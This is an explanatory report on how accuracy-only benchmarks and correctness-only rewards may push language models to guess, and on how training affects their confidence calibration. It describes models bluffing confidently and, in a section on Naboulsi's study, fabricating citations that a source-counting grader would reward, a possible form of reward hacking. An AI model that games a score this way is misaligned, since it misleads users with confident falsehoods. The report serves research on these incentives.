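# Can AI systems be rewarded and evaluated for calibration and robustness, not just accuracy?

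## What accuracy, calibration, abstention and robustness measure

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on what it learned from a vast body of writing. People ask these models for facts, medical advice, proofs and code, and the replies tend to be fluent whether or not they are right. Developers measure how often the replies are right (accuracy) with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Anyone who relies on a reply also needs to know how far to trust it. That depends on whether the model's confidence matches its chance of being right (calibration) and whether its performance holds up on material unlike its training data (robustness). A count of right answers measures neither, and researchers have begun to ask whether other ways of scoring could.

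### How a score reaches the model

In a typical test, a grader compares the model's response to each question with the known answer, and the model's score is the average of the grades. The grader may be a program that matches text, a set of tests that run the model's code, or a second language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe the most common kind, a binary grader, which gives every response either 1 or 0, with 0 for any reply that declines to answer.

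A score can serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each of the model's responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reward for models that reason in writing before they answer. It is a correctness-only reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

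An evaluation metric, by contrast, affects models through people's decisions rather than by changing weights. As Kalai and colleagues point out, developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind, and they also use the scores to help decide which models to deploy. If a cautious model scores below a reckless one, developers are more likely to release the reckless one, even if nobody wanted a reckless model.

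A metric can use a whole test set, but a reward usually has to score one response at a time. A single answer given with 70% confidence is either right or wrong, so checking whether 70% was the correct figure takes many such answers. A training reward for calibration therefore needs a score that works on single answers, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

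Developers seldom publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results in each but no calibration figures in any. They present the review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

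### Accuracy, abstention and coverage

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. An abstention (a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know") lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, whether correctly or not.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why one number cannot capture both accuracy and error rate. In terms of 10,000 questions, a cautious model answers 500 and gets 495 right, while a bold model answers 8,000 and gets 7,200 right. Measured over all 10,000 questions, the bold model has higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%) but also a higher error rate (8% against 0.05%). Neither figure shows which model is better at knowing when to abstain, since the bold model might also get 99% right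 if it answered only the 500 questions on which its confidence was highest.

Even a model that withholds half of its answers at random makes about half as many errors, without identifying which answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at equal coverage, using the error rate among the remaining answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of success, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than that rate, and underconfident if it is lower. Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. A lenient check would compare the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter check looks at each forecast level separately, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast,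 about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on.

Calibration does not show whether any individual answer is right, and a calibrated model may be of little use. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can announce 30% every morning and pass Dawid's test without helping anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

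Four invented models, each answering 100 questions, show how accuracy, calibration and discrimination come apart.

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50% on every answer | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 50 | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 10% on the other 50 (5 right) | Yes | 0.90 |
| C | 50 | 99% on 50 answers (45 right), 60% on the other 50 (5 right) | No, overconfident | 0.90 |
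| D | 80 | 100% on every answer | No, overconfident | 0.50 |

Models A and B are equally accurate and both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence levels help a user decide which answers to check first. Model C ranks its answers exactly as B does but states the wrong confidence levels. Nine in ten of the answers it marks "60%" are wrong, which would mislead a user who took that number at face value. A user who knew about the mismatch could correct for it. Model D has the highest accuracy of the four, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its twenty wrong answers from its eighty correct ones.

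Real models show the same patterns. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its mean estimate was 61.7% and its success rate 10.3%. The problems it did settle nevertheless tended to be ones it had rated higher, which puts it nearer to model C than to model D. (The test covers only problems that the model rated at 50% or more, so it leaves open how well the model judges the ones it considers hopeless.)

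Models can also be underconfident. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), where models had to name the author of a text, the Claude models stated confidence below their actual accuracy, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time.

An overall figure can also hide poor calibration on one type of example. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that a multilingual model had an error of 0.045 over a whole set of Portuguese examples, but 0.312 on those about dates and times.

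### Four ways to read a model's confidence

All of this presupposes a confidence figure, and there are several places to get one.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Stated confidence is the probability of being correct that a model reports for its own answer, as in "I am 80% sure". It requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the only kind of confidence number that an ordinary user sees. However, it is sensitive to how one asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models with three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five verbal labels, and an offer to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the formats measured the same quantity, they should rank the questions similarly.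 The researchers had set a minimum correlation of 0.60, but the highest they found was 0.25. In 13,121 of 15,000 replies, the models put their confidence at 90 or more, yet they passed on about a quarter of those questions when given the option. Passing is inconsistent with 90% confidence, because answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two in three.

How well a model's confidence predicts correctness also depends on when it is measured. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.500, or chance, before the model solved a problem to 0.791 afterwards. On some tasks, stated confidence may carry hardly any information about the answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models judging an author's age, found that for five of them stated confidence was either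 unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model gave it.

The wording of an answer also doesn't make up for a missing numerical confidence estimate. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and that the presence of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

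Another way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities with which it generates its text. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each a probability given what came before. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average instead. A more serious problem is that this figure applies to one specific wording, and a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same correct fact.

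Written reasoning distorts token probability in the opposite direction, by inflating it. The model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the tokens of its final answer become near-certain. Damani and colleagues measured this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. For a model with 63% accuracy, token probability had a calibration error of 0.36. Its AUROC was 0.72, the best of the methods they compared on that dataset, so the inflated probabilities still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well.

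A model can also grade its own answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced this method as P(True). After the model proposes an answer, the researcher shows it that answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability that the model replies "True". P(True) avoids the problem of paraphrase because the model judges the claim, not its wording. Like token probability, it requires access to the model's output probabilities.

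The last method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how many answers agree. If eight of ten sampled answers agree, the confidence is 80%. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that wrong answers vary between samples, and a firm misconception will produce the same wrong answer every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) saw this on 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. For four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight, every extra sample repeated the wrong answer.

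Studies disagree about which way of reading a model's confidence is best. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better (AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models) than agreement with three further samples did (0.765 and 0.790). Ghosh and colleagues, using ten samples for each of 842 questions, found that sample agreement separated them about twice as well as stated confidence. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error in that study (0.037 against 0.070), but because it stayed close to the average success rate of 28%, as model A's did. The studies used different models, questions and numbers of samples, so neither result establishes a general ranking. A calibration figure means little unless the reader knows how confidence was measured.

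### Robustness

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance under a specified distribution shift or change of input. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, such as new topics or another language. Robustness is more demanding than ordinary generalisation, which means doing well on new examples from the same source. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the data a system processes in use may differ from the laboratory's test data as well as from its training data.

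A model can be robust and still perform poorly. If it gets 40% right on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, its accuracy doesn't drop, and *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) counts such a consistently poor model as robust. One remedy is to report the level of performance alongside the drop. Another is to measure effective robustness, which *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) defines as a model's accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy expected from its score on the old data. If models that score 80% on the old data typically score 65% on the new data, a model that scores 80% on the old and 70% on the new has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points.

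The definition also doesn't specify which measure of performance has to hold up. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80 of 100 familiar questions right, so it is calibrated on those questions. If it then gets 40 of 100 unfamiliar questions right and still reports 80%, it is overconfident by 40 points. If it lowered its confidence to 40%, its accuracy would fall just as far, but it would stay calibrated. Accuracy could also hold at 80% on the unfamiliar questions while confidence rises to 99%, in which case only calibration gets worse.

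Models often seem to lower their confidence on harder tasks, but by too little. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before attempting them. On the harder of two benchmarks, every model lowered its estimate by less than its success rate fell, so overconfidence rose from 13 to 15 percentage points for the best-calibrated model (GLM-5.2) and from 38 to 41 for the worst (Qwen3.5-9B). Calibration can differ more between datasets when a model has been trained for it on only one. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on HotpotQA, and its calibration error was 0.03 there but averaged 0.21 across six other datasets.

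### The question about scores

Given these definitions, the report's question has two parts. The first is which scoring changes would give calibrated and robust behaviour the highest average score available to a model with the same knowledge. This can be calculated for any proposed penalty or reward. The second is whether models would then behave that way, which takes experiments to find out, because training can miss the highest-scoring behaviour and a model may have too little information about its own errors to respond to the incentive. Scoring robustness also requires unfamiliar questions. If a test uses only familiar ones, two models that behave alike on those will get the same score even if they behave differently everywhere else, no matter how the scoring treats confidence.

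## Why scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing

Scoring by accuracy gives no credit for either an abstention or a wrong answer, so a model that doesn't know an answer loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put this at the center of their explanation of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. They published a later version in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

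Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that some errors would arise there even if the text contained no mistakes. Scoring comes in when they explain why these errors survive post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the model into an assistant. That argument runs as follows:

1. Binary grading gives a right answer 1 point and an abstention nothing.
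2. Under binary grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining.
3. Most influential benchmarks use binary grading.
4. Developers tune and choose models to do well on those benchmarks.
5. Models therefore go on guessing confidently when they don't know.

The claim about expected scores is mathematical, and anyone can check the claim about benchmarks by reading their rules. The claims about developers and the resulting behaviour are empirical, and there is much less evidence for them.

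### Observation 1 and its proof

The preprint's mathematical claim, Observation 1, concerns a single question with a finite set of plausible replies, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives at least one reply a 1 and every abstention a 0. The model doesn't know which replies will earn the point, so its beliefs form a probability distribution over possible answer keys. Observation 1 states that, whatever those beliefs are, an abstention never has the highest expected grade.

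Let p(r) be the probability that reply r is right. A right reply earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the expected grade of r is p(r). Under every possible answer key, at least one non-abstaining reply is right, so the values of p(r) for the non-abstaining replies add up to at least 1. There are finitely many of these replies, so at least one of them has a positive p(r). Guessing that reply has a higher expected grade than abstaining, which always earns 0.

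Binary grading always gives a model an incentive to guess, but the size of that incentive depends on how guessable the questions are. If there are n possible answers, the best guess is worth at least 1/n of a point on average, and it may be worth little more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A model that guessed on 1,000 such questions could expect about 3 right answers and 997 wrong ones, which would raise its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, blind guessing would get about 250 right.

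Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing by any language model, and that guessing can still raise the score whenever a search doesn't find the answer.

Observation 1 doesn't cover how sure a model sounds. Under binary grading that checks only the date, "September 10" and "possibly September 10, but I'm not sure" earn the same grade, unless the grader mistakes the hedge for an abstention. The mathematics therefore explains why a model would attempt questions it should decline, but not why it would answer them in a confident tone or state 90% confidence. Confidence can rise or fall without affecting such a grade, so something else has to push it upwards.

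### What guessing does to a ranking

Suppose a test has 100 questions and two models can answer the same 60 correctly without guessing. The first guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 10 right. The second abstains on all 40. A third model can answer 68 correctly without guessing and abstains on the rest.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 60, guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
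| Knows 60, abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Knows 68, abstains | 68 | 0 | 32 | 68% |

Accuracy puts the guesser first, ahead even of the model that knows eight more answers. Its lead over the equally knowledgeable model consists of ten lucky guesses, and it paid for them with thirty wrong answers that the accuracy figure doesn't show. (If each wrong answer cost more than a third of a point, the model that knows 60 and abstains would overtake the guesser.)

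The *Nature* article compares two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA. SimpleQA is a benchmark of short factual questions, and its grader records abstentions separately from wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |

The older o4-mini is 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. The lead of o4-mini therefore came from answering more often, not from greater knowledge.

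GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained on the right questions. It answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right (16.0% of the total). Telling it to guess raised its accuracy by 5.8 points. If it kept its original answers and attempted all the questions it had previously declined (63.2% of the total), it got about 9% of those right. OpenAI's own summary shows the same pattern with somewhat different figures. The newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

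Older results for OpenAI and Anthropic models look similar but are harder to interpret. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, rescores published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, subtracting one point for each error. GPT-4o, with 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, drops from second place to sixth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, rises from third to second. Sonnet was right on 44% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 39%, but Sonnet may have attempted easier ones. Without a round in which both models have to guess, as in the comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, these results can't show which model could answer more of the questions correctly.

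That round also suggests that accuracy is a fair measure of how many questions each model can get right, provided the instructions ask every model for its best guess. If the instructions don't say whether to guess, accuracy mixes what a model knows with how willing it is to answer.

### How the influential benchmarks grade

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard are curated collections that had three benchmarks in common. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a single benchmark.

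| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BBH | Choosing the right option or matching the answer exactly | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | A final answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Text that follows the instructions, such as a word limit | None |
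| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | Minimal |

Only WildBench, which uses real users' requests, gives any credit for uncertainty, and even there a bluff may score higher. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from the rubric that "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, but they didn't measure how the grader treats such replies. They add that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, which would reward bluffing even more.

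The review supports the claim that binary grading is the norm, though its ten benchmarks, taken from prominent leaderboards, are not a random sample. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and in some of them "I don't know" is the correct answer. One such test describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Kalai and colleagues reply that a few such evaluations have little influence when the ones that get most of the attention reward guessing.

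The ten evaluations also differ in how much they reward guessing. A blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, whereas a patch written without understanding the fault will rarely pass software tests. And when a multiple-choice test has no option to abstain, a model that picks a letter without knowing the answer is following the instructions. Such tests promote bluffing elsewhere only if the habit carries over to answering users' open questions, and the review of grading rules can't show whether it does.

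Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of fields, reports calibration error next to accuracy. When the preprint appeared, most models tested on it had calibration errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues don't accept calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero while giving users only false answers. The researchers would prefer that such a model withhold its answers, particularly from people who ignore warnings.

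### Do developers choose models by accuracy?

The preprint's evidence is that companies publish these scores. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, among others, and OpenAI has reported its models' results on several of the same benchmarks. This shows that developers consider the scores worth advertising, but not that any company turned down a more cautious model because it scored lower. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and makes the weaker claim that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

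OpenAI's conduct counts partly against that claim. Its SimpleQA comparison comes from the system card for GPT-5, the safety and performance report released with the model, so the company was tracking errors separately from accuracy. It also released the newer model despite its lower accuracy score. Pressure to score well on accuracy evidently didn't prevent either decision. But SimpleQA is one benchmark, and a company can accept a small loss there while competing on accuracy everywhere else. Tracking errors is also different from tracking calibration, and none of the nine technical reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed covered calibration.

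The incentive to guess also matters more when the competing models are similar. If two versions of a model have the same knowledge, choosing by accuracy will always favour the one that guesses more, but a version that knows far more than the other may win even though it abstains. On SimpleQA, the instruction to guess added 5.8 points to GPT-5-mini's accuracy, so a cautious rival would have needed to know the answers to about another 6% of the questions to match it. Where new models improve by more than that, a cautious one can still rank first.

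Ravikumar distinguishes between training rewards, the choice of which model to release, and product decisions. A company offering a medical or legal service, for example, would base its product decisions on how errors would affect its customers. Changing how leaderboards score abstention would affect the choice of model to release, but it would affect training only where a benchmark also supplies rewards.

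He also considers a serious objection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved their models' abstention through post-training aimed at honesty, while the main benchmarks went on scoring as before. If that is possible, benchmark reform looks optional. Ravikumar replies with two findings by other researchers:

- Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average across 20 datasets, though they compared only two pairs of models.
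- Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made models more likely to call on software tools that weren't available, even though the training had involved no tools.

The result on tools is some evidence that the habit of always answering carries over from one kind of task to another. But both findings concern training, and neither study changed a leaderboard. They give reason to suspect correctness-only rewards, but the effect of public rankings is still only a plausible inference. Ravikumar treats his central claim as a conjecture and says he would withdraw it if post-training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a test of abstention that includes tasks no model could complete with the information given.

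### Would models guess anyway?

The broadest criticism of the incentive argument is that models would make things up under any scoring system. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue this in *Incentives or Ontology?* from the workings of the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer computes a likely next token from patterns in text. In their view, it has no internal means of withholding an answer, and a low token probability reflects a lack of precedent in the training text rather than recognition of ignorance. They argue that where the training text is sparse, the model fills the gap with text that fits the patterns it has learned. If so, incentives could change the style of the output but not remove the cause of the fabrication.

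A transformer always has to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know." Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write this, but deny that it can identify when the answer is appropriate. The SimpleQA figures suggest that it can. If GPT-5-mini had no information about its own chances of being right, it should have done about as well on the questions it declined as on those it answered, but it seems to have done far worse. The trivia results of Meyer and colleagues also suggest that models have this ability, since stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.93.

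Ackermann and Emanuilov tested a Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks a claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it blocked all false answers, which is good evidence for external checking on subjects that a database covers. It doesn't show that changing the reward would fail to reduce false answers, and Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that incentives may make guesses less frequent. They disagree with Kalai and colleagues mainly about whether hallucination can be eliminated. Kalai and colleagues respond to the claim that it is inevitable with a deliberately trivial system that never hallucinates but would be of little use as an assistant, because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

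A more practical alternative explanation is that models learn to bluff from the people who rate them. In much post-training, raters compare replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward reflects that preference. This could explain the confident tone, which Observation 1 does not. If it is the main cause, rescoring the ten benchmarks would not remove it, because models would still be rewarded for sounding sure.

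Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate what models can't do from what training encourages them to do. As Naboulsi notes, Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, taken before and after different stages of post-training, and checked whether the works they cited existed. Some questions concerned well-known works, some concerned real but obscure ones, and some had no genuine source.

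Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. When models were explicitly asked for citations, the change in fabrication was 47.8 percentage points higher in post-trained models than in models that had only been pretrained. Asking only for a longer answer had less effect, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which were real. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A grader who counted sources without checking them would therefore have favoured the models that invented more of them.

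This fits the idea that training rewards bluffing, but one prediction failed. Naboulsi had registered in advance that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting. It didn't, either in the original twelve versions or after three more were added. The other results also have a simpler explanation. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that has learned to supply what people ask for will supply citations whether or not it has any. Naboulsi concludes that reward could be a cause, but that proving it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

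## How training changes a model's confidence

Some experiments on confidence change only the training and keep the starting model and data the same. Others follow one model through the stages of training. Most of these studies measure confidence using token probabilities, which are available at every stage, even if the model hasn't learned to report a percentage. Pretraining tends to produce realistic probabilities and post-training tends to push them too high, although post-training methods differ and some of the miscalibration is easy to correct.

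### Why pretraining favours realistic probabilities

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some context the next token is "rain" 30% of the time. A model that gives "rain" a probability of q has an expected loss of −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q), if all other tokens count as one alternative. The loss is 0.61 at q = 0.3, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 1.64 at q = 0.9. Overconfidence raises the loss because the loss is lowest when q equals the true frequency, 0.3.

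Kalai and colleagues give a similar argument for whole texts. They group together all the texts to which the model gives a probability above some cut-off. Let M be the model's total probability for the group and P the share of real training text that falls in it. If M is 0.6 and P is 0.5, the model gives these texts too much probability. Multiplying each of their probabilities by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, changes the loss by −P ln s + ln(sM + 1 − M). At s = 1 the slope of this change is M − P, or 0.1 here, so making s slightly smaller lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 2/3, where the group's total probability is exactly 0.5. If training has brought a model to a minimum of the loss, M should therefore be close to P, as long as the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

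The gap between M and P, which Kalai and colleagues call δ, is a weak test of calibration because it compares totals at a single cut-off. A model that gave every text the same probability would pass without having learned anything.

### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

A pretrained model with a small δ must generate some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with judging it. Their judging test mixes real training texts, all of them valid, with an equal share of randomly chosen falsehoods. The judge is the language model itself, which accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false texts. With V as the number of valid texts, the theorem is:

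error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The factor of two arises in both kinds of misclassification. A falsehood that the judge wrongly accepts adds 1/(2E) to the misclassification rate, because E falsehoods share half of the test. The judge accepts it because the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much. When the judge wrongly rejects valid texts, the factor of two depends on calibration. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training data does. The valid texts there can account for at most V/E of it, and the rest goes to falsehoods.

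If a person's birthday is missing from the training data and the model always names a date, it can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects all 365 dates, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

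A second theorem estimates how common such gaps are. It builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. For facts with no pattern to them, the theorem implies that a calibrated model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised the facts that appear once, but their share indicates how many others are missing from its training data.

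The full lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus δ, 2/E and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays with a 20% singleton rate and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

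The analysis uses a simplified setting in which each fact can be written in only one way and questions follow the same distribution as the training data. It is consistent with models rarely getting capital cities wrong, since those appear many times in the data. It explains invented references less well, because most publications also appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from how neural networks store such details.

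Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination started near zero and rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was largest where many facts appeared only once. The result supports the trade-off in the theorem, though the simulations were on a far smaller scale than the training of a commercial model.

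### Realistic text is not the same as honest confidence

The calibration in these theorems concerns the distribution of text, not what a model reports about its own answers. The model that assigns each birthday a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated by this standard, but its user sees only one date, not the 0.3% probability behind it. If post-training taught the model to answer "I don't know" instead, the user would be better informed, but the model's output would look less like the training text and δ would grow. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a good assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

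A rise in δ after post-training is therefore not evidence of harm. Post-training would be harmful if it raised the model's confidence in the answers it gives above its rate of success on them. This is easier to measure with multiple-choice questions, because the probability of the letter "B" is also the probability of answer B, and there is no need to add up the probabilities of different paraphrases.

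### Fine-tuning and preference training

The best-known comparison of this kind is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, whose charts Kalai and colleagues reprint. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its success rate on multiple-choice questions, but the match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* included a similar comparison. Moon (2026), however, notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that Anthropic's post-trained models looked miscalibrated only until the researchers adjusted a single number, the temperature.

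Post-training, which both comparisons treat as a single step, usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked one as better. A reinforcement learning stage may follow, which rewards only correctness on problems that a program can check. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on 22,267 factual questions at each of these three stages. They looked at answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%.

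| Stage completed | Right, at 95% or more | Wrong, at 95% or more | Share of these answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% of questions | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Highly confident errors became almost fourteen times as common, both because the model gave four times as many highly confident answers and because the share of those answers that were wrong roughly tripled. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of them, but that limit is rough because three tokens at 95% each give the whole answer a probability of only 86%. Answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage, so the comparison between stages is fair.

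Without that control, the measure can be misleading. In a second family of models, based on Mistral-7B, highly confident errors dropped from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had begun to answer in full sentences, and its average token probability fell because a sentence can be worded in many ways.

Huang and colleagues also claim that post-training multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35 across five released pairs of models. That figure deserves caution because their tables conflict. In one, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, while in another it rises on both of the question sets that make up the total. They attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat format used with post-trained models, but their own results cast doubt on this. When they asked post-trained models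 questions without the chat format, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. The pretrained versions had made 63, 92 and 18, respectively. By these counts, the chat format accounts for between half and 85% of the increase.

Comparing a model's calibration across training stages can't show whether new data or a new training objective caused a change, because each stage introduces both. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) avoids this problem by training one small model, Qwen3-4B, on identical data with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, made calibration worse.

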